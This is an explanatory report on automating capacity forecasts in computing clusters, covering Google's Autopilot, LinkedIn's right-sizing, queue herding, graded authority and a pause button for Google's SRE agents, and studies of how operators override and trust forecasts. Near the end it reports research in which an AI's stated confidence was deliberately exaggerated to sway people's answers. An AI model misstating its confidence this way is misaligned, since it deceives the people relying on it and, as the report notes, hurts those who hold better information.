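A forecast can also appear more accurate than it is when a tool uses it to cap a program's processor use. If the program needs more than the cap allows, the records will show use at the cap, and a model trained on those records will predict use near that level. Autopilot, Google's right-sizing tool, mostly avoids this problem because it has data on how much each job used and can calculate how any other limit would have performed. The exception is when the system kills a program for exceeding its memory limit, because the data then don't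 show how much memory the program would have gone on to use.

Once a policy is acting, Sethi and Sen recommend monitoring the load forecast instead of the capacity forecast, because the policy changes how many machines are running, which generally doesn't affect load. They suggest an alarm that goes off when the forecast has exceeded actual load by more than a set share of that load in ten of the last twelve hours. Their post sets this share to 0.02 and calls it 20%, but 0.02 is 2% in their formula, so an operator who wants 20% would need to enter 0.2.

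Load can depend on capacity, though. If users submit more jobs when earlier ones finish quickly, as Shmueli and Feitelson's records suggest, adding machines for a forecast load may itself raise demand to the forecast level.

The operator can better measure the tool's effect by letting it act on most services and leaving a few, chosen at random, under the old method. If the two groups are similar and don't affect each other, the difference in their shortages and idle capacity shows the tool's effect. Whenever the old method is worse, the services left under it have more shortages or idle capacity, so this comparison makes most sense where a shortage does little harm.

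### When everyone moves to the shortest queue

Wait-time forecasts can change outcomes even when the tool takes no action, because users who see them may move their jobs. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (He, Yang and Yu, 2025) simulates what happens when everyone goes to the queue that looks shortest. The simulation has two queues, each with one server that takes a minute per customer on average. About 198 customers set out every 100 minutes, and each takes 100 minutes to arrive.

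Both queues start empty, and ties go to queue 1. For the first 100 minutes, nobody has arrived yet, so both queues look empty and everyone heads for queue 1. When the first of them arrive, newcomers switch to queue 2. Over the next 100 minutes, 198 people reach queue 1, which can serve only about 100 of them, while the server at queue 2 is idle. Then the roles reverse, and the two queues keep rising and falling in opposite directions. The average wait is nearly three times as long as it would be without the travel delay.

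Breaking ties at random only delays the swings until one queue becomes noticeably longer. He and colleagues propose sending people to each queue at random, roughly in proportion to its capacity, and steering only a small extra fraction to the shorter one. With two queues of equal capacity, 52% might go to the shorter and 48% to the longer. They prove that when the system is nearly full, the queues stay balanced for a range of such fractions. Not everyone has to obey, so an app only needs to persuade some extra people to choose the shorter queue.

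Jobs reach a cluster almost instantly, but users may still act on old information. Someone may read a forecast, spend an hour copying data to the cluster that looked quieter, and only then submit the job. If a forecast updates only once an hour, anyone who reads it between updates is also using information that may be up to an hour old.

A wait-time forecast stops being forecast-only once the people who might act on it can see it. A small trial can be misleading. If 2% of users see the forecast, they can move to the shorter queue without lengthening it much, and their waits will fall. The same forecast might make waits longer once everyone can see it. Operators should therefore increase the share of users in steps and watch for swings between queues.

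### Google's Autopilot, as of 2020

*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of a forecasting tool moving through these stages. Google's internal clusters run jobs made up of many identical tasks, each with a limit on processor use and memory. The system kills any task that runs out of memory, so job owners used to request much more than they needed, even though Google charged them for what they reserved.

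Autopilot sets these limits from past use. Its simpler method gives recent measurements more weight, and the weight of a memory measurement halves every 48 hours. For most large jobs, it takes the 98th percentile of the weighted measurements and adds a margin of 10% to 15%. It then uses the highest value from the past hour, so limits rise quickly and fall slowly.

The other method uses machine learning. It runs many simple models, which use different margins and discount older data at different rates. It scores each one on how often its limit would have been too low or too high and how often the limit would have changed. The model with the best record for a job sets that job's limit. Rzadca and colleagues chose simple models partly because job owners need to understand why a limit changed.

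#### From simulation to release

Google's engineers tested each new method in four steps:

1. They simulated it on records from a representative sample of jobs. This was enough to decide whether a method deserved more work, but it couldn't show how a job would react to being slowed or killed.
2. They ran it in production alongside the existing methods and logged its recommendations without acting on them. They looked at averages and also at the jobs on which it did worst, which revealed both programming errors and unintended effects.
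3. They let it set limits for a small fraction of users in one cluster and compared the results with those of other users. If a job failed there, its traffic would move to other clusters.
4. They released it cluster by cluster, with gaps of several hours, and could reverse the release if something looked wrong.

Job owners could understand how Autopilot set limits before they joined, because the standard monitoring dashboard showed the limits it would have set for every job, including those with manual limits. Rzadca and colleagues describe a new version of a program that used more and more memory. Its monitoring began paging engineers at about 17:30, but none of them raised the memory limit until 19:30. The researchers think Autopilot would probably have raised it early enough to prevent the failures and give engineers time to find the fault.

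After the simulations and small trials, Google made Autopilot the default for all new jobs and for existing small jobs, those with a total limit of up to roughly ten machines. It told owners well in advance and let them opt out, and there was practically no backlash. Owners of larger production jobs still had to opt in explicitly. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for more than 48% of resource use across Google's clusters.

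#### Results for 500 jobs

Rzadca and colleagues compared 500 jobs before and after they moved to Autopilot in the same month.

| | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of memory limit unused | 75% | 20% |
| Median share unused | 84% | 17% |
| Unused memory, in machines | 1,870 | 162 |
| Job-days with an out-of-memory failure | 348 | 48 |

A job-day is one job running for one day. With 500 jobs, a month has about 15,000 job-days, so the share with a failure fell from about 2.3% to 0.3%, even though the limits were much tighter.

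Some of the improvement may have other causes, as Rzadca and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison could include only jobs that had moved successfully, which they consider a minor problem because most moves succeeded. Small jobs had mostly moved earlier, so the 500 jobs were larger than usual. A trial with randomly chosen large jobs would have been more convincing, but it was impractical at a useful scale because owners had to consent.

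Moving to Autopilot also changed how the system enforced limits. Almost all of the 500 jobs had used hard limits, under which a task dies as soon as it exceeds its limit. Autopilot uses soft limits, which let a task exceed its limit while the machine has memory to spare. A separate sample of manually managed jobs provides mixed evidence on the effect of this change. Those with soft limits had fewer failures per task than those with hard limits (0.019 a day compared with 0.069), but had failures on more days (2.5% compared with 1.3%). Under Autopilot, fewer than 0.5% of job-days had a failure.

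Another bias may come from owners who joined because they had just had a bad month, since their failures would probably have fallen anyway. The memory saving is harder to explain this way, because owners rarely change manual limits. In a sample of 10,000 manually managed jobs, they made only 334 changes in a month.

#### Owners who kept some control

Some teams at Google knew things about their jobs that past usage didn't show. For example, the load on the company's file servers rises almost linearly with the total size of the files they manage. Other teams had spent years refining their own scaling programs. Google let these teams keep their own methods by writing custom recommenders. A custom recommender calculates a job's resource limits or number of tasks, and Autopilot carries out the changes. Three months after Google introduced this option, custom recommenders managed 13% of the resources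 in its clusters.

Tighter limits also exposed old bugs. When one team's job began running out of memory under Autopilot, the team blamed the tool's method of setting limits. It took a few weeks to find the real cause, a rare bug that made the team's own program write to memory outside its allotted area. Before moving a job, an operator could reduce such confusion by saving the job's failure history and testing the job for a few days at the limit the tool would set. If the job fails under the new limit, temporarily raising the limit may show whether the job needs more memory or has a fault.

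#### Since 2020

Google doesn't seem to have published newer figures on Autopilot's internal use. Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues analyzed records from eight Google clusters for May 2019 and also found that automatically adjusting tasks' limits was effective. Two of them helped develop Autopilot, so this is not independent confirmation.

The simpler method in Google's internal Autopilot inspired the Vertical Pod Autoscaler, which sets limits for programs in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters. Google's cloud customers can use this autoscaler with a Kubernetes service also called Autopilot (Denniss, 2025). That service is a separate product, so its adoption is not evidence of how Google's engineers use the internal tool.

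### Right-sizing at LinkedIn

LinkedIn was also acting on forecasts automatically by 2022. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Greykite* that capacity planning there had been manual and reactive, and usually left services with too many machines. Their software forecasts the load in the busiest minute of each hour for hundreds of services. An automatic system uses these forecasts to right-size services, making hundreds of changes a day. It had been running for more than two years when the paper was written.

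A dashboard shows each service's projected peak next to its allocated capacity, so an owner can see why the system might remove machines. Hosseini and colleagues consider explanations essential to trust. People wanted to know why a forecast had changed and whether it included the latest product launch, so the software breaks each forecast into parts such as trend, season and holidays. The team first worked closely with a few important customers, whose success then persuaded others.

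Hosseini and colleagues report savings of millions of dollars and significantly fewer incidents caused by a lack of capacity, but they don't give incident counts from before and after or a comparison with services outside the system. They also don't say what standard the forecasts had to meet before LinkedIn let them trigger changes. Their account is good evidence that automatic right-sizing can run for years at a large company, but it gives other operators little help in setting their own standards.

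### Authority for newer agents

Google now applies staged authority to AI agents, programs that use language models to investigate problems and choose actions. These agents respond to faults instead of forecasting demand, but operators face the same question of when to let them act. The company's 2026 white paper, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, defines five levels ("SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running):

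- **L0:** people do the work.
- **L1:** the agent investigates and suggests causes, and people do the rest.
- **L2:** the agent can carry out a plan once a person has approved it.
- **L3:** the agent acts without approval in specific, well-defined cases.
- **L4:** the agent manages whole incidents, including new kinds, and changes its approach if the first attempt fails.

Google's main agent for incidents, AI Operator, works at two of these levels. It needs a person's approval for critical operations (L2) but acts alone on minor incidents (L3). After each action, it waits to see whether the alert clears and investigates again if it doesn't. If it can't find the cause, it passes the case to an engineer with its notes.

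To move from L2 to L3, an agent must show sustained success on incidents for which human experts have confirmed the right response. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the confirmed action exactly, including the program version, so a suggestion to go back to an unspecified earlier version fails. The test measures agreement with experts, though in some incidents a different action might have worked as well.

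Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the success rate that Google requires, or how often AI Operator's own actions succeed. They report that in a trial at L1, suggested causes cut the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%. That result supports giving engineers suggestions, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe to act alone.

An agent's authority also depends on the current risk. Agents can't change production systems directly. They send each request to a separate control program, which first simulates the action and checks that it concerns an open incident and doesn't conflict with other changes. Moving traffic away from a group of machines may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at a regional peak, so if the risk looks high, the control program lowers the request from L3 to L2 and requires an engineer's approval. Operators could apply the same idea to forecasts,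 for instance by requiring approval whenever the load is outside the range of the training data.

Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent's current actions, block new ones, or withdraw L3 authority everywhere. In *AI in SRE*, a post introducing the white paper, Malesevic and Heiser, two of its contributors, add that agents must have an automated or manual backup and that existing automation that works well without AI can stay.

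A manual backup needs people who can still do the work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that it is counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially when manual work can't keep up with the scale of the systems, and that engineers should move to designing safeguards. But withdrawing L3 authority during a major outage would send engineers many approval requests when they are busiest, for work they now rarely do. Operators can test whether their engineers could cope by practicing the switch back to manual approval on an ordinary day.

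## How operators follow, adjust and override forecasts

The evidence on overrides comes from companies that forecast product sales, and from laboratory and online experiments in which most participants had no expertise in the task. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

### Three reasons to override

An operator may override a forecast because they have information the tool lacks, prefer a different safety margin, or dislike the forecast.

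The best reason to override a forecast is having information that the tool didn't use. For example, a tool forecasts that a web service will peak at 400 requests per second on Friday. The on-call engineer knows that a product launch will add about 200, so she raises the forecast to 600. If the tool had already included the launch, her change would count the extra requests twice.

Planners in other fields describe similar cases. For *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting*, Hewage, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues (2025) spoke to officials at the US aid agency USAID about clinics in developing countries. Local planners there change the system's forecasts when they know a product is being discontinued or when the records understate demand, for instance because a clinic ran out of stock. A cluster's records also understate demand if they show only the jobs that ran while the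 machine was full.

A planner can agree with a forecast and still hold extra nodes as a safety margin, because a shortage would be expensive. Suppose a tool forecasts demand of 100 nodes, the planner holds 120, and demand turns out to be 105. As a forecast, 120 is less accurate than 100, since it misses by 15 nodes instead of 5. But if each missing node costs $18 an hour and each idle one $2, holding 120 is the better capacity decision, because it costs $30 an hour and holding 100 would have cost $90.

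The planner should therefore leave the forecast at 100 and record the extra 20 nodes separately. Otherwise, someone may later read "120" as the expected demand and add another margin. If the tool provides quantiles, the planner can use a higher one instead of changing the forecast. The USAID officials told Hewage and colleagues that decision-makers there were most interested in the upper bounds of prediction intervals because they wanted to avoid running out.

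Planners sometimes adjust a forecast because they dislike the tool. A planner who remembers that it missed last month's peak may add 30% to this month's forecast, with no evidence that the error will recur. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) list a large error in the previous forecast and a bias towards optimism among the causes of adjustments. A planner whose logs show that the tool has been about 10% too low for weeks has evidence about the tool and can reasonably correct for the error.

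### What happened when planners adjusted sales forecasts

The best-known field evidence comes from *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which covers more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes at four companies. Software forecast the sales of each product, and planners could then change the number. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

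In an earlier working paper on the companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied three manufacturers, which forecast a month ahead, and a retailer, which forecast a week ahead. They split the upward and downward adjustments each into a smaller and a larger half, and counted how often the adjustments in each half moved the forecast in the right direction. They also compared the median percentage error before and after adjustment.

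| Adjustment | Right direction, smaller half | Right direction, larger half | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The retailer's planners doubled the median error when they raised a forecast, partly because they often confused the forecast with the decision about how much to stock. Some of their "errors" were therefore safety margins, and the records don't show how many were worth their cost.

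The manufacturers' upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the mean error from 29.1% to 39.6%, because a few very large mistakes outweighed the benefit of the typical adjustment. Planners also seem to have misread the evidence rather than just getting the timing wrong. At the manufacturers, a third of the adjustments that followed one in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction, whereas if a promotion had only worked a month late, the next month's adjustment should usually have been in the right direction.

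Planners may have made some of the changes because the software forecast poorly. At the retailer, assuming that sales would equal the last recorded figure was more accurate than both the system's forecast and the planners' adjusted version. Before debating overrides, an operator can run the same check by testing whether the tool is more accurate than a forecast that repeats last week's figure.

#### Which rules would have helped

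Adjusting forecasts takes time. According to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an account for practitioners, the food manufacturer's planners changed 91% of their forecasts, and the pharmaceutical company spent about 80 person-hours a month in review meetings. A ban on small adjustments would save some of that time but would not have made the forecasts better. When Fildes and colleagues used later data to test a ban on the smaller half of adjustments, the mean error for the downward group rose from 30% to 36% at the manufacturers and from 24% to 27% at the retailer. The rejected downward adjustments had mostly been in the right direction. For upward adjustments, the ban raised the manufacturers' mean error slightly and made little difference at the retailer.

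Halving every adjustment had mixed results. At the retailer, it cut the mean error of forecasts adjusted upward from 48% to 39% but raised the error of those adjusted downward from 24% to 28%. A statistical model did better. It used past cases to estimate separate weights for each company's upward and downward adjustments, and it cut the retailer's error on upward adjustments to 27%, slightly below the 30% error of the software's unadjusted forecasts.

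If service owners have predicted 1,000 extra nodes for past launches and the launches needed 400, a capacity planner could plan for 40% of the next prediction. This works only while owners keep predicting in the same way. They may raise their estimates once they learn that the planner discounts them.

Later data support the difference between upward and downward changes, but give less reason to believe that planners use private knowledge well. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products, and large downward changes helped most. The paper found little evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information that the software lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Correcting the adjusted forecasts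 for bias helped here as well.

#### What carries over to capacity planning

A capacity planner also starts with a statistical forecast and a list of coming events, and hears about many of those events from people with a stake in the forecast. A service owner who would suffer in a shortage but doesn't pay for idle machines has a reason to predict too much growth. It therefore makes sense for the planner to ask for more evidence for a large upward adjustment than for a small one, and to compare the owner's new prediction with past ones.

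The advantage of downward adjustments carries over less well to computing clusters. In the sales data, lowering forecasts made them more accurate on average. But if a shortage costs nine times as much as idle capacity, a planner who removes machines to match a lower forecast can lose money even when that forecast is more accurate, so the planner still needs to add a safety margin to it.

Planners at computing centers may also have better information than sales planners. A sales planner can't know exactly how many people will respond to a promotion, but the administrator of a national facility may know that a project will receive two million node-hours from April. The sales studies probably understate how useful such knowledge is. They are also of little help in predicting how well planners adjust forecasts for machine purchases, because they cover forecasts for the next week or month, and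 a planner who buys machines every few years has almost no past adjustments to learn from.

### Adjustments by language models

Language models can now make the same kind of adjustment, but in early tests they did no better than people. *Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2023) compared 123 people with five models of that time on retail forecasts. ChatGPT-4 and Bing were about as accurate as the people, and the other three were worse. Both people and models made larger errors during promotions, when adjustments should be most useful.

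By 2026, an agent based on a language model could greatly improve forecasts in at least some cases. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. For ticket sales on one domestic air route, a statistical model predicted that sales would stay at their earlier level through the Spring Festival holiday, but they fell sharply. The agent looked up the same festival in the previous year's lunar calendar and made two changes to the forecast, one for the days before the holiday and one for the holiday itself. The average error during the holiday fell from 857 tickets a day to 102. Prophet, a forecasting program that had the holiday dates, was off by 507.

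The result covers one holiday on one route, and the comparison was only with statistical programs. A planner who remembered last year's festival might have made the same correction. The result still suggests that a tool can use a calendar to account for some events, which leaves fewer cases where an operator has information the tool lacks. A cluster's maintenance calendar and list of conference deadlines would be natural places to start.

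### Giving up on a tool after it errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on people rejecting forecasts out of dislike. In one, 361 people used data from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. First, some made 15 practice forecasts and saw the results, some saw a statistical model's forecasts and the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

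The model's average error was about 23 percentile points, compared with 27 for people. Yet people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Seeing their own larger errors didn't discourage people from using their own forecasts in the same way. The result held when people predicted airline traffic, where the model's errors were about half as large as theirs, and when they chose between the model and another person. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of practice forecasts found that the model did better. In three of the four experiments that compared groups, even these people were clearly less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform.

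Participants had to accept or reject the model for all ten students at once, which is more like a center's decision to adopt a tool than an engineer's decision about a single alert.

#### A small amount of control

People accept an imperfect model more readily if they can change its forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, told participants that a model for predicting test scores was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Only 32% chose it when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten points, and 73% when they could replace any ten of its 20 forecasts.

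The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to whether people chose the model. In a second experiment, 47% chose it when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to ten points, 71% by up to five and 68% by up to two. Those allowed ten points moved forecasts by five on average, and those allowed two moved them by 1.3. People who could adjust the forecasts got better results because more of them used the model.

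A center could let planners change routine forecasts by up to, say, 5% for any reason. A bad change would do little harm, and planners might be more willing to use the tool. A launch that doubles the load needs a separate process, in which the planner names the event and can make a change of any size. Some teams at Google kept far more control by writing their own methods for Autopilot to carry out.

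#### When people prefer an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often give *more* weight to advice from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's or woman's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Some read that the number came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Logg and colleagues measured the weight on advice:

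(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A planner who first expects to need 100 nodes, sees a forecast of 140 and settles on 118 has given the forecast a weight of 18/40, or 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when the same number came from people.

These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most of the experiments compared it with another adviser instead of the participant's own judgment. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no results also chose the model more often than their own judgment. Both sets of findings are consistent with an operator who welcomes a new tool but stops relying on it after seeing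 it fail.

Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Experienced operators may do the same, although an administrator who has run one cluster for ten years may know much more about it than those professionals knew about their test questions.

In newer experiments, blatant mistakes put people off algorithms more than mistakes of the same size that are harder to spot. People also avoid other people who make blatant mistakes, so part of what looks like prejudice against machines may be a reaction to obvious errors. Operators can use simple checks to filter out obviously wrong forecasts, such as a two-minute wait when the queue is visibly full, before anyone sees them.

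Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found another cause in seven studies of consumers: people tend to assume that an algorithm, unlike a person, can't learn from its mistakes. A center that retrains its tool every week should tell operators so and show them whether the tool's errors have become smaller since last month.

### Keeping a log of overrides

An operator can find out whether overrides help by recording five things for each decision:

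1. The operator's own choice before seeing the forecast.
2. The forecast, which nobody may edit afterwards.
3. The final choice.
4. The reason for any difference, chosen from a short list. For an event, the entry also gives its name, dates and expected effect.
5. The outcome and what it cost.

The order matters because a forecast influences whoever sees it. In the 2016 experiments, participants who saw the model's number before making their own forecast ended up 8 points away from it on average, compared with 19 points for those who didn't see it. An engineer who tries to recall an initial opinion after reading the forecast will probably report something too close to it. Since recording a choice every time is tedious, engineers could do so in a random fifth of cases.

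A free-text box isn't enough to record why planners change forecasts. Three of the four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied had one in their software, but planners filled it in irregularly and couldn't use it to explain their past changes. Trip.com's agent is a better model for a log because it never overwrites the original forecast, records the evidence for every change, and later compares the original and adjusted forecasts with what happened.

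The simplest way to score an adjustment to a forecast quantity is by the change in absolute error. If the tool forecasts 400 requests per second, the engineer changes this to 600 and 560 arrive, the error falls from 160 to 40. The operator can average these changes separately for each reason for adjusting. Safety margins need to be scored in money, because they are meant to differ from the expected demand.

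### Scoring a two-way choice

Suppose an engineer has to say each day whether the next day's load will exceed the present capacity, and a forecasting tool also answers yes or no. Over 100 days, the tool is right 80 times. The engineer follows it on 72 of the 80 days when it is right, and on 12 of the 20 days when it is wrong.

| | Engineer follows | Engineer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 72 (correct) | 8 (wrong) | 80 |
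| Tool wrong | 12 (wrong) | 8 (correct) | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The engineer is correct on 72 + 8 = 80 days, the same as someone who accepts every answer. Under-reliance is 8/80, or 10%, and over-reliance is 12/20, or 60%. The 16 overrides corrected eight mistakes and introduced eight new ones. Sixteen cases are too few for a firm judgment, because the engineer's true success rate when overriding could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

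The engineer's first choices separate two kinds of over-reliance that this table combines. Suppose the engineer's first choice matched the tool's answer on 60 days, and both were right on 55 of them and wrong on five. On the other 40 days they differed, and the tool was right on 25 and the engineer on 15. If the engineer never changed an answer on days of agreement, five of the 12 cases of over-reliance were mistakes that the engineer would have made without the tool. In the other seven, the engineer switched from a correct answer to the tool's wrong one.

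*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures that use the person's first choice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first choice was wrong and the advice is correct. Here the engineer switched on 17 of 25 such days, or 68%. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first choice when it was correct and the advice is wrong. The engineer did this on 8 of 15 such days, or 53%.

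### Why hindsight misjudges good decisions

All of these measures score a decision by its outcome, so a good decision can look bad. Suppose an engineer receives ten well-calibrated alerts, each giving a 30% chance of a shortage, and the threshold for renting extra machines is 20%. The engineer should rent them every time, but about seven of the ten shortages will not happen, and a table based on outcomes will count those seven decisions as over-reliance. A colleague who ignored one of those seven alerts will get full marks by luck. An engineer who tries to improve this score will learn to ignore alerts that are worth acting on.

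A count of right and wrong answers also treats every mistake as equally serious. Following the tool is a serious mistake when it has a 10% chance of being right and the operator has a 90% chance, but barely a mistake when the chances are 49% and 51%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises both objections to the usual definition and proposes a measure based on expected results.

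Their reliance level is the share of *disagreements* in which the person goes with the tool. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often the person and the tool are each right in such circumstances, and picks whichever is right more often. The ideal decision-maker can't see the future, so the comparison doesn't penalize a sensible choice that turns out badly.

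#### Two sources of loss

In the example, the engineer followed the tool on 24 of the 40 days when they disagreed, so the reliance level was 60%. Suppose the engineer could also see whether a product launch was due the next day.

| Days of disagreement | Number | Tool right | Engineer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch due | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| No launch due | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 15 |

The calculation has four steps:

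1. **Baseline.** Always using the tool gives 80 correct days and always using the engineer's first answer gives 70. The baseline is the better of the two, 80.
2. **Benchmark.** The ideal decision-maker trusts the engineer when a launch is due and the tool otherwise. That gives 12 + 21 correct answers, plus the 55 days when both were right, or 88.
3. **Reliance loss.** This is what someone would lose by following the tool too often or too rarely, even if they chose the best cases for it. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool on 24 of 40 days, exactly as often as the engineer did, so this loss is zero.
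4. **Discrimination loss.** This is what remains, the loss from following the tool on the wrong days. Here it is 88 − 80, or all eight days.

The engineer overrode the tool as often as the ideal decision-maker would, but sometimes on the wrong days. For example, the engineer may have overridden it on ten of the 16 launch days and on six other days. Showing the launch calendar next to the forecast would be more useful than telling the engineer to be more skeptical of the tool, as a manager might do after seeing the 60% over-reliance rate.

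A second engineer, who overrode the tool only on eight of the launch days, would be right on about 84 days. Nobody could do better with eight overrides, so the discrimination loss is zero and the reliance loss is four days. This engineer recognizes the right cases but defers to the tool too often, and does need encouragement to override.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, eight days here, so that different tasks can be compared. They also warn about overfitting, because if the log describes each day in so much detail that no two are alike, an ideal decision-maker who has learned from those same days will always seem right. To avoid this, an operator should use a few broad groups, such as launch and no launch, and estimate the rates from one period before scoring another.

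#### What the measure found in earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments with AI systems that are now several years old. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explaining the AI's answers didn't improve the results, and Bansal's group suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it somewhat more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

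In another experiment, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions. An operator should check whether the same is true of their forecasting tool before trying to improve overrides. If an ideal decision-maker would barely outperform the tool, the best policy may be to leave its forecasts unchanged except when a specific event calls for an adjustment.

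### A fair trial in a running center

Logs show how well operators chose under the existing rules, but not how they would behave under different ones. To test whether free overrides do more good than harm, a center could let operators change any forecast for any reason in some weeks, and in the others only for a named event that the tool has no data on. Operators would see the same forecasts and keep the same log throughout, and could always step in during an emergency.

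The center should assign the rules at random to whole weeks, for all queues together. Assigning them to individual jobs wouldn't work, because jobs compete for the same nodes and one that starts earlier may delay another. Assigning them to individual operators is risky, because operators discuss decisions and take over each other's shifts. Neighboring weeks tend to be similar, so the center can pair them and toss a coin to decide which week in each pair gets which rule. It should set the maintenance calendar before the coin tosses.

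The center should pick one main measure in advance, such as the combined cost of shortages, idle nodes and missed deadlines across all queues. Forecast accuracy is a poor choice because a sensible safety margin can make forecasts less accurate. The share of forecasts that operators follow is also a poor choice because it counts following a bad forecast as a success. The center has to count each week under the rule it was assigned, even if operators broke that rule, because otherwise the difficult weeks may be counted mostly under one rule.

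**Length.** Suppose the weekly cost varies with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, and a difference of 10% would matter. An unpaired comparison would need about 63 weeks under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Pairing shortens this considerably. If costs in neighboring weeks have a correlation of 0.75, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of about 14%, and the number of pairs needed is roughly

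7.85 × (14/10)² ≈ 16,

or 32 weeks. A center can estimate the variation from last year's records before deciding whether the trial is worth running.

**Spillover.** Testing a rule by comparing queues instead of weeks can give a false result. If the rule moves 100 hours of waiting from queue A to queue B, A will look 200 hours better than B, although total waiting hasn't changed. Switching the whole center at once avoids this, but a backlog from one week can then spill into the next. The center can leave the first day or two of each week out of the analysis, or use longer periods if backlogs take longer to clear. It should also count jobs that users send to other centers, because their leaving can make a queue look shorter.

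Operators who get used to leaving forecasts alone in restricted weeks may also do so in free weeks, which would make the two rules' effects look more similar than they are. A group of centers could avoid this by assigning each center one rule for the whole trial, but the trial would need many centers because each would count as a single unit.

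## How stated confidence and past errors change trust

If a tool's stated probabilities became more accurate, operators might report more trust in it, follow it more selectively, or make better decisions with it. In experiments, one of these effects often occurs without the others, so a gain in one is poor evidence of a gain in another.

The experiments on stated confidence all recruited people online for short tasks with small payments. Only the studies of alarms and automation included trained staff, such as nurses and pilots. None of these studies observed operators of computing clusters. Several experiments also used preset answers instead of a working model, so they show how people respond to the numbers they are shown, regardless of how capable AI was at the time.

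### Experiments up to 2024

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which 72 people used facts such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After giving an answer, participants could switch to a model's prediction. Those who saw the model's confidence switched more often when it was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. Showing confidence therefore made people more selective about when to switch, but their final answers were no more accurate.

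The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both the model and the people. People were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model did better than people even where its confidence was lowest, so they gained nothing by rejecting a doubtful prediction. The same may happen on a cluster when a chaotic workload makes a forecast uncertain, since the operator probably can't predict the workload either. Stated confidence is more useful to an operator who has information the tool lacks, such as the date of a launch.

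In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that overstating an AI's confidence could make people's final answers more accurate. In tasks such as dating a painting, people changed their answers only about half the time after receiving advice, although the advice was usually better than their own judgment. The researchers modeled how people reacted to advice and used that model to choose how much to exaggerate the stated confidence. In a test on British participants, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with exaggerated confidence than with the original confidence values.

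For example, suppose an engineer and a tool disagree on a yes-or-no question, and the tool is right in 80% of such cases. If the engineer follows the tool half the time, the final answer is right in 50% of these cases. If exaggerating the tool's confidence leads the engineer to follow it 70% of the time, that figure rises to 62%. But if the tool is right in only 40% of disagreements, the same exaggeration lowers the figure from 50% to 46%. Exaggeration is therefore likely to hurt an engineer who has good information that the tool lacks.

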